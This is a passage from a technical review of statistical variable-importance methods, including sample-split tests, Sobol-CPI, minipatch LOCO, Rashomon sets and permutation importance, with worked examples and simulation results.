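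Sample splitting does not solve every problem of this kind. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) compares two variances to test whether a treatment works better for some people than for others. Both variances use an estimate of each person's probability of receiving the treatment, and errors in that estimate cancel if it is the same in both. Splitting the sample forces two separate estimates, and the remaining bias can invalidate the test. The predictive scores of Williamson and colleagues avoid this difficulty because each is flat at its maximum, so the errors in one do not have to cancel those in the other.

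*MATCH* (2026) offers another remedy, a test statistic with a multiplier that keeps its variance positive when importance is zero. The test needs only one split of the data, into cases for fitting and cases for testing.

### Testing against a minimum importance

With enough data, a test will find even a uselessly small importance statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose a minimum β and test whether ψ exceeds it. A clinic might decide, for example, that a measurement has to raise accuracy by at least 0.02 to be worth its cost. Write v for the estimated predictive power with all inputs and vₛ for the estimate without s, each from its own share of the cases. The test statistic is

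t = (v − vₛ − β) / SE

where SE² is the variance of v plus the variance of vₛ. At the 5 percent level, the analyst concludes that ψ exceeds β when t is greater than 1.645. Sample splitting is still necessary, because the hypothesis under test is that ψ lies anywhere between 0 and β, and that range includes zero. Setting β to 0 gives the test of zero importance, which Williamson and colleagues used in their HIV analysis.

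The same calculation gives a lower confidence bound, v − vₛ − 1.645 × SE. It is valid in large samples whether or not the importance is zero.

### How the method performed in simulations

Williamson and colleagues tested the method on the simulated outcome from the previous section, with coefficients of 2.5 for X1 and 3.5 for X2 and independent inputs. The true importance of X2 is 0.236 for accuracy and 0.221 for AUC, compared with 0.136 and 0.105 for X1. They generated 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes between 100 and 4,000.

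They compared four learners, each with and without five-fold cross-fitting: a correctly specified probit regression, a generalised additive model (which adds up a smooth curve for each input), a random forest and the Super Learner. With cross-fitting, the share of 95 percent intervals that contained the true importance (their coverage) rose towards 95 percent for all four learners as the samples grew. Without it, coverage still reached that level for the probit regression and the additive model, but not for the random forest and the Super Learner, which are the most able to memorise their training data.

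Further simulations added two inputs, X3 and X4, with zero importance. The sample-split test's false-positive rate stayed at the chosen level with every cross-fitted learner but exceeded it without cross-fitting. Williamson and colleagues also report high power at all sample sizes, but they measured it on X2, whose accuracy importance of 0.236 is easy to detect. If removing an input lowers accuracy from 0.93 to 0.91, the sample-split test detects the difference only about a third of the time with 1,000 cases.

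The estimates for the useful inputs also became biased when there were many irrelevant inputs and few cases, and their intervals covered the truth too rarely. Both problems faded in larger samples. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not use all the information in the data and call a more powerful one "an important unresolved need".

### Sobol-CPI

Refitting has a further weakness, which is that the two fitted functions make separate errors. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, propose Sobol-CPI, which uses one predictive model for both scores. Since μ₋ⱼ is an average of μ over the possible values of Xⱼ, the method can estimate it without refitting:

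1. Fit a model that predicts Y from all the inputs.
2. Regress Xⱼ on the other inputs and keep the residuals.
3. For each held-out case, create m new values of Xⱼ. Each is the regression's prediction for that case plus a residual from a randomly chosen case.
4. Average the model's predictions over the m new values. This average stands in for the best prediction without Xⱼ.
5. Subtract the model's mean squared error on the original data from the mean squared error of these averages, and multiply the difference by m/(m + 1).

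The last factor corrects for the randomness of using a finite number of new values. For example, if the model is X1 and m is 1, replacing X1 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 2.28. Half of that increase is 0.64, the correct importance. Step 3 assumes that the residuals are independent of the other inputs, as they are when all inputs are jointly normal. Otherwise, the method needs a different way to draw new values.

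Sobol-CPI still requires a regression for every input, but predicting one input from the others may be easier than predicting the outcome Y. These regressions also need no outcome data, which helps when Y is expensive to measure.

Its main advantage is what Reyero Lobo and colleagues call double robustness, which means that, under mild conditions, the estimate for an input with zero importance goes to zero if either the predictive model or the method of drawing new values is right. For example, suppose the model is the faulty formula 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2. If the new values of X2 have the correct relation to X1, they predict Y as well as the old ones, so the error stays at 1.072 and the importance of X2 is 0. If the model is X1 alone, it ignores X2, so the new values make no difference however they are drawn. Refitting lacks this property. Even if the function without X2 is exactly right, comparing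 it with the faulty formula gives an importance of 1 − 1.072 = −0.072.

When both parts are slightly wrong, the errors tend to multiply. For example, if the analyst keeps the faulty formula and also uses a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.6 to predict X2 from X1, Sobol-CPI with m = 1 gives 0.0045. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models with normal inputs, the bias at zero importance shrinks like 1/n² for Sobol-CPI with m = 1 and like 1/n for refitting.

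Double robustness protects only against false discoveries. If the predictive model wrongly leaves out a useful input, Sobol-CPI also gives that input zero importance. A small m gives the strongest protection for inputs with zero importance, but a large m gives more precise estimates for inputs that matter.

When the importance is zero, the usual standard error for Sobol-CPI shrinks too fast, as it does with refitting. Verdinelli and Wasserman address this by widening the interval by c/√n for some constant c. Any positive c works in large samples, so theory is little help in choosing one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest a smaller correction based on the faster rate. They also suggest a Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks to compare each case's loss before and after Xⱼ is replaced. The test's false-positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the total variation distance between the true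 and estimated distributions of Xⱼ given the other inputs. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any one event.

In a linear simulation with 100 correlated inputs, a quarter of them important, Sobol-CPI with m = 1 had the highest power. The sample-split method of Williamson and colleagues had little power and was the only one whose false-positive rate exceeded 5 percent, staying within that limit only in large samples. These results agree with the calculation above, but the inputs were jointly normal, which suits the way Sobol-CPI draws new values. In a nonlinear simulation, the comparison was less fair because the sample-split method used only boosted trees, to save computing time, while the others used a Super Learner.

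### Lazy training

Computing time matters most for large neural networks. Refitting with p inputs requires training p + 1 networks. A shortcut is to replace the input with its mean and reuse the original network. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, call this "dropout" and show that it overstates the importance of correlated inputs. In the running example, replacing X1 with its mean of 0 makes every prediction 0. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 2, so X1 appears to have an importance of 1 instead of 0.64, because the model isn't refitted to use X2 in place of X1.

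Lazy training gives it that chance without training a new network. Write h for the network and θ for its fitted parameters. The analyst replaces the input with its mean and approximates the network's response to a small parameter change Δ by a straight line:

h(x; θ + Δ) ≈ h(x; θ) + Δ · ∇h(x; θ)

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Finding the best Δ is now a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and takes far less time than training. In the running example the "network" is linear, with coefficients 1 and 0. Once X1 is fixed at 0, an unpenalised regression changes the coefficient of X2 from 0 to 0.6, which gives the correct predictor 0.6 × X2 and an importance of 0.64.

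The penalty moves the result back towards dropout. If the regression minimises the mean squared error plus Δ², for instance, the coefficient of X2 rises only to 0.3 and the importance of X1 is 0.73.

Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, extend the method to yes-or-no outcomes by replacing the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression. Gao and colleagues had shown that the error of the reduced network shrinks at the rate n^(-1/4), but the plug-in argument requires a strictly faster rate. Singh and colleagues prove the faster rate under conditions on the penalty and the network's gradients and size.

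The size condition is hard to reconcile with practice. It requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n / log n, which is about 8 for 5,000 cases. The paper's simulations use 5,000 cases and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, which has more than 3,000 weights. The condition restricts growth and sets no limit at a given n, but it hardly describes a network this large. The paper also justifies its assumption about the gradients partly with results for networks that have far more parameters than they need.

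Their significance test has a more basic problem. It scores both networks on the same held-out cases and divides the difference by a standard error, assuming that the estimate is approximately normal when the importance is zero. But at zero importance the two best predictors coincide, so the variance in the test's formula is zero. Sample splitting is meant to handle this case. Lazy training can reduce the computation needed for the estimate, but a valid test still needs one of the remedies above.

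### A limit on every test

When zero importance is equivalent to conditional independence, a test of one is a test of the other. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test of conditional independence can work without assumptions. Suppose all variables are continuous and a test wrongly rejects at most 5 percent of the time in every population where Xⱼ and Y are conditionally independent. Then it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time in every population where they are conditionally dependent, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time regardless of the data. The result holds for every sample size, even if all variables are bounded.

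An artificial example shows why. In one population, Y depends on Xⱼ. A second population is the same, except that another input's digits from the tenth decimal place onwards encode the value of Xⱼ, and Y depends only on that code. Xⱼ is redundant in the second population because the best predictor can use the code instead. Anyone who knew the code could check for it, but there are infinitely many possible codes, and the test must keep its false-positive rate low for all of them. Data with an unknown code look just like data from the first population, so the test cannot reject often in the first population either.

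The difficulty comes from conditioning on a continuous input. To test whether Xⱼ and Y are related at all, an analyst can shuffle Xⱼ and see whether the relationship disappears. If the only other input is a yes-or-no variable, the analyst can shuffle Xⱼ within each of the two groups. With a continuous input, no two cases share exactly the same value, so there are no groups to shuffle within.

The theorem is consistent with the guarantees of Williamson and colleagues because they assume that the learner approaches the best predictor faster than n^(-1/4). This assumption rules out populations with a code hidden in the tenth decimal place, since no practical learner would find it. Their test therefore controls false positives only when the learner converges fast enough, and we cannot confirm from the data alone that it does.

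Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. It regresses Xⱼ and Y separately on the other inputs and checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. It mainly requires that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the conditional means shrink faster than 1/n, so one accurate regression can partly make up for a poorer one. But the test can miss a dependence that leaves the residuals uncorrelated, as in the earlier example Y = X² when X is independent of the other inputs.

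Analysts can also test importance when they know the distribution of Xⱼ given the other inputs, as they do in a randomised trial, where they assign the treatment themselves. The Wilcoxon test for Sobol-CPI then keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level for any sample size, even if the predictive model is poor.

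## What misspecification does to importance

Analysts often read a fitted model's importance scores as facts about the population. Williamson and colleagues object that a valuable input can look unimportant simply because a particular algorithm makes little use of it. The argument behind this objection has three steps:

1. A model-based measure describes the fitted function.
2. The fitted function may differ from the best predictor.
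3. The measure may therefore differ from intrinsic importance, and it may be too low or too high.

These measures describe the fitted function almost by definition. Once a model is fitted, its coefficients and SHAP values no longer depend on the outcomes. Permutation importance uses the outcomes, but if the function does not use an input, shuffling that input changes no prediction and the score is zero, however closely the input is related to Y. LOCO is a partial exception because it compares two fitted functions. Fisher and colleagues call this comparison "algorithm reliance" and note that it does not measure how much either function relies on the input. LOCO still depends on the functions that one learner produced, and both can be wrong.

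It is more debatable whether fitted functions differ from the best predictor in ways that matter. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out inputs that add no information, so that a fitted model relies mainly on the informative ones. They report support for this from experiments with gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and the Super Learner. These results are a good reason to worry less about flexible learners with plenty of data, but they concern which inputs score near zero, and the other inputs' scores can still be wrong. Filtering also fails when a learner's form cannot express the best predictor.

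### Two linear fits

Suppose Y = X1² + X2 + noise, where X1 and X2 are independent and standard normal and the noise has variance 1. Without X1, the best predictor replaces X1² with its mean, 1. This raises the mean squared error by the variance of X1², which is 2, so the intrinsic importance of X1 is 2. The intrinsic importance of X2 is 1.

With unlimited data, a linear regression returns the formula 1 + X2. It gives X1 a coefficient of 0 because large positive and large negative values of X1 both go with high values of Y, and the two trends cancel. Any measure taken from this formula gives X1 no importance, even though X1 is the more important input. Refitting the regression without X1 doesn't change this, because it returns the same formula.

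A linear fit can also give importance to an input that has none. Let Y = X1² − 1 + noise and X2 = X1² − 1 + U, where U is independent of X1 and the noise and has mean 0 and variance 2. X2 is a noisy copy of X1² − 1, which X1 determines exactly, so the intrinsic importance of X2 is 0. But X1 is uncorrelated with both Y and X2, so its coefficient in the regression is 0. The coefficient of X2 is its covariance with Y divided by its variance, or 2/4 = 0.5. Shuffling X2 raises the regression's mean squared error from 2 to 4, so X2's permutation importance is 2.

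The intrinsic importance of X1 in this example depends on the distribution of U. If U has the same distribution as X1² − 1, the two contribute equally to X2, and the best prediction from X2 alone is 0.5 × X2. Its mean squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the best predictor overall, so X1 has an intrinsic importance of 1. The linear regression relies on the wrong input, and more data would only bring its fit closer to 0.5 × X2.

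### The size and direction of the error

For measures that refit the model, Zhao and Williamson give an exact formula for the error. Write f for the function fitted with all inputs, f₋ⱼ for the function fitted without Xⱼ, and R for the mean squared error on new cases. The squared-error identity splits the error of each function into the error of the best predictor and a squared distance:

R(f) = R(μ) + E[(f − μ)²]

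R(f₋ⱼ) = R(μ₋ⱼ) + E[(f₋ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ)²]

The fitted importance is R(f₋ⱼ) − R(f), and the intrinsic importance ψ is R(μ₋ⱼ) − R(μ). Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

[R(f₋ⱼ) − R(f)] − ψ = E[(f₋ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ)²] − E[(f − μ)²]

The fitted importance is therefore too low when the full model is further from its best predictor than the reduced model is from its own, and too high in the opposite case. Both cases occur in the linear examples, with U distributed like X1² − 1:

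| Outcome | Input | Squared distance, reduced model | Squared distance, full model | Fitted importance | Intrinsic importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1² + X2 + noise | X1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| X1² + X2 + noise | X2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X1² − 1 + noise | X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1² − 1 + noise | X2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the linear model misses X1² completely both with and without X2, so the errors cancel and the difference is correct. The same thing happens whenever the learner gets the effect of Xⱼ right and makes the same mistake about the other inputs with or without Xⱼ. In the first row, the learner gets the effect of X1 wrong, so the errors don't cancel. A poor model can thus give the right importance for one input and a badly wrong one for another.

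The formula does not cover permutation importance or SHAP, which do not involve a reduced model.

### Minipatch LOCO

Zhao and Williamson use the formula to connect intrinsic importance with minipatch LOCO, a method that Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022) proposed in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*. A minipatch is a random subset of both the cases and the inputs. The method has four steps:

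1. Draw many minipatches and fit the same learner to each.
2. For each case, average the predictions of all fits whose minipatches exclude that case. This is the prediction with all inputs.
3. Average again, using only those fits whose minipatches also exclude Xⱼ. This is the prediction without Xⱼ.
4. Subtract the case's loss under the full prediction from its loss under the reduced one. The mean of these differences is the estimated importance, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error.

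The analyst does not have to set data aside or refit anything for each input. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) calls the inference "essentially free" once the ensemble exists.

However, the method measures importance for this particular ensemble, which depends on the learner, the data and the size of the minipatches. Suppose that Y is linear in many independent standard normal inputs, the learner is ordinary linear regression, and each minipatch contains a share γ of the inputs. Xⱼ then appears in a share γ of the fits, so the averaged prediction gives it a coefficient of about γβⱼ instead of βⱼ. Through this coefficient, Xⱼ adds (1 − γ)²βⱼ² to the squared error of the full prediction. It adds βⱼ² to the error of the reduced prediction, which ignores it. Removing Xⱼ therefore costs

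βⱼ² − (1 − γ)²βⱼ² = γ(2 − γ)βⱼ²

The intrinsic importance is βⱼ². Gan and colleagues derive this expression along with a smaller term, which arises because the other inputs appear in slightly more of the fits when Xⱼ is absent. That term usually makes the importance of a useless input slightly negative. If γ is 0.8, the ensemble's importance is about 96 percent of the intrinsic value. One setting Gan and colleagues suggest is sampling √M of the M inputs. With 100 inputs, γ is then 0.1, and the ensemble's importance is only about 19 percent of the intrinsic value, even though the learner is correctly specified.

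*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026), a successor to the method, samples some inputs more often than others. By the same reasoning, an input that appears in more minipatches would keep a larger share of its βⱼ².

Zhao and Williamson prove that minipatch LOCO and the estimator of Williamson and colleagues have the same large-sample distribution, centred on the intrinsic importance, under four conditions:

- The full and reduced predictions both approach their best predictors faster than n^(-1/4), the same rate that the estimator of Williamson and colleagues requires.
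- The case-by-case differences in loss approach those of the best predictors.
- Each method gives valid inference for its own target.
- The differences in loss under the best predictors have a positive variance, which excludes proxies and other inputs with zero importance.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Gan and colleagues require γ to stay below some constant smaller than 1 for their intervals to be valid. Every useful input is then missing from a fixed share of the fits, so the ensemble falls short of the best predictor even if each fit is the best possible for its inputs. In the linear example, the importance stays about (1 − γ)²βⱼ² too low no matter how many cases the analyst collects. When γ is 0.8, the shortfall is only about 4 percent of βⱼ², which many applications can tolerate, but exact agreement requires γ to approach 1.

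### A simulation with good and poor learners

Zhao and Williamson compared the two methods on 200 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 cases and 60 independent standard normal inputs. Only X1 and X2 affect the yes-or-no outcome. The paper gives the probability of a yes as exp(2 × X1 − 2 × X2), which exceeds 1 whenever X1 is greater than X2. The intended formula must be the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−2 × X1 + 2 × X2)). The paper uses that function in its other simulation, and it reproduces the intrinsic importance reported for X1, 0.0710 in squared-error units.

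Each minipatch ensemble had 500 minipatches, each containing 80 percent of the cases and 80 percent of the inputs. The three forests differed in the number of trees and in how finely the trees could divide the data. For each learner, Zhao and Williamson also computed a reference value for the importance of X1 in the fitted model. The last column gives the coverage of the 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Learner | Reference value | Mean estimate | Coverage of 0.0710 |
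|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minipatch LOCO | Logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0692 | 92.0% |
| Minipatch LOCO | Linear regression | 0.0571 | 0.0588 | 58.5% |
| Minipatch LOCO | Strong forest | 0.0690 | 0.0540 | 8.0% |
| Minipatch LOCO | Middle forest | 0.0672 | 0.0496 | 0.5% |
| Minipatch LOCO | Weak forest | 0.0612 | 0.0363 | 0% |
| Intrinsic estimator | Logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0720 | 88.0% |
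| Intrinsic estimator | Linear regression | 0.0571 | 0.0619 | 90.0% |
| Intrinsic estimator | Forest | 0.0690 | 0.0592 | 57.5% |

The logistic regression has the right form, so its reference value almost equals the intrinsic importance. The linear regression's reference value is about 0.014 too low because the model has the wrong form. With both inputs, the probability follows a steep S-shaped curve, and its squared distance from the best straight line is about 0.015. Without X1, the best predictor is a much flatter curve, and the squared distance is only about 0.001. The difference between these two squared distances is the error in the reference value. Minipatch LOCO with linear regression estimates its own reference value well, but its intervals often miss the intrinsic importance.

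Misspecification explains much less of the forests' results. The strong forest's reference value is 0.002 below the intrinsic importance, but its mean estimate is 0.017 below. For each of the three minipatch forests, at most 11 percent of the intervals contained that forest's own reference value. Zhao and Williamson treat this comparison as descriptive because each reference value is fixed, while the true target changes with every data set. The forest results therefore show that the estimates were poor at this sample size, but they are weak evidence about the effects of misspecification.

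### Does the intrinsic definition help if the estimate still depends on the learner?

The same table supports a serious objection to intrinsic importance, which is that a definition without a learner may seem to offer little if the estimate still depends on the learner. The estimator of intrinsic importance also did badly with poor learners, averaging 0.0619 with linear regression and reaching only 57.5 percent coverage with a forest. Coverage with linear regression was 90 percent, but this was because the intervals were very wide, with an average standard error of 0.024, about a third of the importance itself.

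*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the objection. It shows that, for many losses, the error of an estimated LOCO importance is the reduced model's excess error minus the full model's, plus sampling error of order n^(-1/2). Under squared error, this is Zhao and Williamson's formula with sampling error added. Williamson and colleagues can neglect the excess errors because they assume that the learner converges faster than n^(-1/4). Paillard and colleagues consider this unlikely for large neural networks and random forests, and cite typical rates for large neural networks that are slower than n^(-1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of inputs. Even at that rate, with 20 inputs, halving the error would take about four million times as many cases. Learning can be much faster when the data have simpler structure, but an analyst cannot count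 on that.

The objection is right that a learner-free definition does not make estimates independent of the learner or limit how wrong they can be. The definition's advantage is that it gives all learners the same target. If linear regression gives 0.06 and logistic regression gives 0.07, at least one of them is wrong about the intrinsic importance, although both numbers could correctly describe their own fitted models.

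With a common target, the analyst can also improve the estimate. Intrinsic importance is the difference between two lowest possible errors, one with Xⱼ and one without. On enough new cases, the function with the lower error is closer to the best predictor, so the analyst can look for the best learner with Xⱼ and the best learner without it separately. In the example Y = X1² + X2 + noise, the linear regression has a mean squared error of 3. A learner that can fit curves would approach 1, which would show that the linear regression's importance of 0 for X1 is unreliable. This comparison only ranks the learners the analyst has tried, and all of them may still be far from the best predictor. Reyero Lobo and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty about the model belongs in the estimation and the statistical guarantees, not in the definition of importance.

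### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models can also disagree about importance when none is clearly worse than the others, which is called the Rashomon effect. Under squared error, two functions that reach the lowest possible error must make the same predictions for practically everyone in the population. Disagreement therefore arises among models that are only close to the best, or when inputs duplicate each other and different formulas can give the same predictions.

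Fisher and colleagues describe the disagreement as a range. They choose a benchmark model, a model class and a tolerance ε, and define the Rashomon set as every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above the benchmark's. Model reliance is a model's loss after shuffling an input divided by its loss before, so a value of 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest model reliance in the set.

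In the running example, the lowest possible mean squared error is 1. Among formulas b₁ × X1 + b₂ × X2 with an error of at most 1.1, the one that relies most on the proxy X2 is about 0.65 × X1 + 0.35 × X2. Shuffling X2 raises its error from 1.1 to 1.25, a ratio of 1.14. The formula that relies least on X2 is 1.18 × X1 + 0.18 × X2, with a ratio of 0.97. It uses X2 so badly that shuffling X2 lowers the error. The model class reliance of X2 is the range from 0.97 to 1.14. As the tolerance above the lowest error shrinks to zero, the range shrinks to 1, the best predictor's reliance on X2.

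No accurate model in the class relies much on the input if the upper end of the range is close to 1, and every accurate model relies on it heavily if the lower end is far above 1. If the benchmark is the best predictor and some model in the set ignores Xⱼ, then removing Xⱼ raises the loss by at most ε, so its intrinsic importance is at most ε.

Fisher and colleagues used a set of models to study the COMPAS risk score. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied a model's error by 1.00 to 1.56, depending on the model. Shuffling age, prior offences and whether the current charge is a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61. These ranges do not overlap, so every model relied more on the second group of inputs than any model did on race and sex.

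However, a narrow range does not prove accuracy. For the outcome X1² + X2 + noise, shuffling X1 leaves the expected error of every linear formula unchanged, because X1 is uncorrelated with both Y and X2. The model class reliance of X1 in the linear class is therefore exactly 1, which indicates no importance, even though X1 is the most important input.

Fisher and colleagues tested how much curvature their range can tolerate. They simulated the outcome X1 + 2 × X2 − c × (X1² + X2²) plus noise, used only linear models, and checked how often their intervals covered the reliance of the true conditional mean. Coverage reached the intended 95 percent up to c = 0.3, where ordinary bootstrap intervals for a single linear fit already fell short. From c = 0.4, both methods fell below 95 percent. Larger samples generally made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Their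 intervals were also two to four times as wide as the bootstrap intervals.

Studies of decision trees suggest that the choice among near-optimal models can strongly affect importance rankings. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares input rankings based on the single best tree with those based on at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. It measures their agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes data set but −0.22 on the "bank" data set. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised it to 0.89 and 0.64, respectively.

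The choice of model class and tolerance also matters. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends Rashomon sets across several kinds of model. In one of its comparisons, a set restricted to decision trees included some trees that predicted worse than a constant, and some of the permutation scores were negative. Analysts should therefore check that the models they collect predict well in absolute terms, as well as being close to the best of their class.

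### When useful inputs are missing

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, use Rashomon sets for another problem, in which some useful inputs were never recorded. They want to estimate the importance of Xⱼ in the best predictor that uses both the recorded and the missing inputs. Fixing the missing inputs at any combination of values turns this predictor into a function of the recorded inputs alone.

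The analyst must supply an upper limit on the loss of each of these functions in the recorded data. If the model class can express them, they all belong to the Rashomon set defined by that limit. The UNIVERSE interval runs from the lowest to the highest importance in the set. Donnelly and colleagues then widen it to allow for sampling error and for differences between groups of people whose values of the missing inputs differ.

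In tests on partly artificial data built from four real data sets, with a hidden group label as the missing input, the intervals contained the true importance in more than the intended 80 percent of trials. But the method was given the correct loss limit and the correct allowance for differences between groups. In practice an analyst must guess both, and the guarantee depends on how accurate those guesses are.

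Donnelly and colleagues also studied a credit data set in which an external risk score was important to every near-optimal tree. Their best tree was wrong in 29 percent of cases. When they raised the loss limit to 32 percent, the interval for the score reached zero, even with no allowance for differences between groups. The interval shows only that the data do not rule out a replacement for the score, so their conclusion that other features could easily replace it goes too far. It does not show whether a bank could find and collect such a feature.

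The intrinsic importance of the score measures what the score adds to the other recorded inputs, so the absence of income from the data does not by itself make it wrong. UNIVERSE examines how much the score's importance could change with more inputs, and it measures importance by shuffling an input instead of removing it.

### Averaging predictions before measuring importance

When several models are equally good, Paillard and colleagues recommend averaging their predictions and measuring the importance of the combined model, rather than averaging the importance scores from each model. Under squared error, if the models' predictions differ, the combined model has a lower error than the average error of the individual models. Averaging the importance scores does not reduce the individual models' errors.

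In the running example, the formulas 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2 and 1.3 × X1 − 0.3 × X2 each give X2 an importance of −0.072 when compared with the correct reduced model, X1. Averaging the two scores therefore also gives −0.072, whereas averaging the two formulas gives X1, which yields the correct importance of 0.

Paillard and colleagues compared the two approaches on three standard test functions with 20 inputs and 512 cases, using neural networks. Averaging the predictions gave more accurate LOCO importances and separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better on all three functions. It made little difference for conditional permutation importance, because that method applies the same model to the original and altered inputs, so most of the model's error cancels.

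They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. An ensemble of ten boosted-tree models reached an R-squared of 0.62, while the individual models averaged 0.54. The ensemble gave clear importance to two proteins, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, that earlier research had linked to insulin and body fat. With averaged scores, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

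Paillard and colleagues also give a formula for the benefit of averaging. By this formula, averaging the predictions of B models should multiply the error in the importance, apart from sampling error, by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B, where ρ is the correlation between the models' predictions. This holds only if the full and reduced models have equally large systematic errors, meaning errors that all the models in an ensemble share. For the outcome X1² + X2 + noise, linear regressions on independent samples have a ρ of 0, so by this formula the error should almost disappear when B is large. But an average of linear models is still linear, so the estimated importance of X1 stays near 0 instead of approaching 2.

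## Permutation importance

Permutation importance needs only one fitted function. The analyst shuffles the values of one input, such as blood pressure, among the patients and records how much the prediction error grows.

Breiman's original version, for random forests, tests each tree on its out-of-bag cases, which are the cases that the tree did not use for its growth. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, write out the procedure, which Breiman had described only in words:

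1. For each tree, compute the mean squared error on its out-of-bag cases.
2. Shuffle the values of Xⱼ among those cases and compute the error again.
3. Subtract the original error from the error after shuffling.
4. Average the differences over all trees.

The general form works for any fitted function f and any loss. The analyst compares the average loss of f on a data set before and after shuffling the column for Xⱼ. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the ratio of the two losses. They average over all possible shuffles, so the result does not depend on one random draw.

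### What the score converges to

Suppose that the fitted function is the best predictor μ. Write X′ for a case's inputs after an independent draw from the overall distribution of Xⱼ has replaced the value of Xⱼ. Splitting Y − μ(X′) into (Y − μ(X)) + (μ(X) − μ(X′)) and squaring gives

E[(Y − μ(X′))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²] = E[(μ(X) − μ(X′))²]

The cross term vanishes because the new value is unrelated to Y. If μ is linear and Xⱼ has coefficient βⱼ, the right-hand side is βⱼ² times the average squared difference between two independent draws of Xⱼ, which is twice the variance:

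permutation importance = 2 × βⱼ² × Var(Xⱼ)

In the running example, permutation importance is 2 for X1 and 0 for X2. The formula does not contain the correlation between the inputs, so the values are the same at a correlation of 0, 0.6 or 0.99.

Shuffling X1 raises the error from 1 to 3, giving a score of 2. This is surprisingly large, because ignoring all the inputs and always predicting the average of Y would raise the error by only 1. The shuffled values add noise to the predictions, because the function still uses them even though they no longer carry information about Y.

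A fitted model's score also depends on whether the analyst computes it on the training data or on new cases. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, show that when a least-squares regression is scored on its own training data, an input's average permutation importance is twice its squared fitted coefficient times its sample variance. For the formula 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2, the proxy X2 therefore scores 0.18 if its sample variance is 1. On new cases, shuffling X2 raises the error only from 1.072 to 1.18, a score of 0.108. The weight on X2 fits the training cases better than it fits the population, so shuffling X2 reduces accuracy less on new cases.

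### How correlation enters

Bénard and colleagues split the limit into three terms. Among cases with the same values of the other inputs, μ(X) and μ(X′) are independent of each other, but they may have different means and variances. For any two independent quantities A and B,

E[(A − B)²] = Var(A) + Var(B) + (E[A] − E[B])²

Applying this within each group of cases and averaging over the groups gives

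E[(μ(X) − μ(X′))²] = E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ⱼ)] + E[Var(μ(X′) | X₋ⱼ)] + E[(E[μ(X) | X₋ⱼ] − E[μ(X′) | X₋ⱼ])²]

The first term is the intrinsic importance of Xⱼ in squared-error units. The second, labelled "free variation" in the table below, is the variation in the predictions when Xⱼ varies independently of the other inputs. The last is the "shift", the average squared change that shuffling causes in a group's mean prediction. The table shows the formula applied to X1 in the running example and in a second example, where the outcome is the product of the two inputs plus noise.

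| Outcome | Correlation | Intrinsic importance | Free variation | Shift | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + noise | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 2 |
| X1 + noise | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| X1 × X2 + noise | 0.6 | 0.64 | 1 | 1.08 | 2.72 |
| X1 × X2 + noise | 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 |

In the running example, the shift grows by exactly as much as intrinsic importance falls. With the product, permutation importance rises with the correlation while intrinsic importance falls, so an analyst who used permutation importance to decide which measurement to drop could easily drop the wrong one. Bénard and colleagues accept that permutation importance is suitable for ranking all influential inputs for discussion with experts, as long as the inputs do not interact.

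Software packages also define permutation importance differently. The R package ranger follows Breiman's version, and the Python library scikit-learn scores the whole forest on separate test data. Both versions have the limit above. The R package randomForestSRC also offers a version that shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. Averaging cancels the noise from the shuffled values, which removes the free variation from the score, so X1 scores 1 instead of 2. When inputs interact, the two definitions can rank them differently. The R package randomForest divides Breiman's score by the standard deviation of the error differences. Bénard and colleagues object that this standard deviation is close to zero for a useless input, which can make its normalised score large.

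### The Sobol-MDA

To recover the intrinsic importance alone, Bénard and colleagues replace the shuffling with a procedure that ignores a tree's splits on Xⱼ. They call it the Sobol-MDA, after the Sobol index and "mean decrease accuracy", another name for permutation importance:

1. Send all training cases and out-of-bag cases down each tree. At a split on Xⱼ, send each case down both branches, so that it may reach several leaves.
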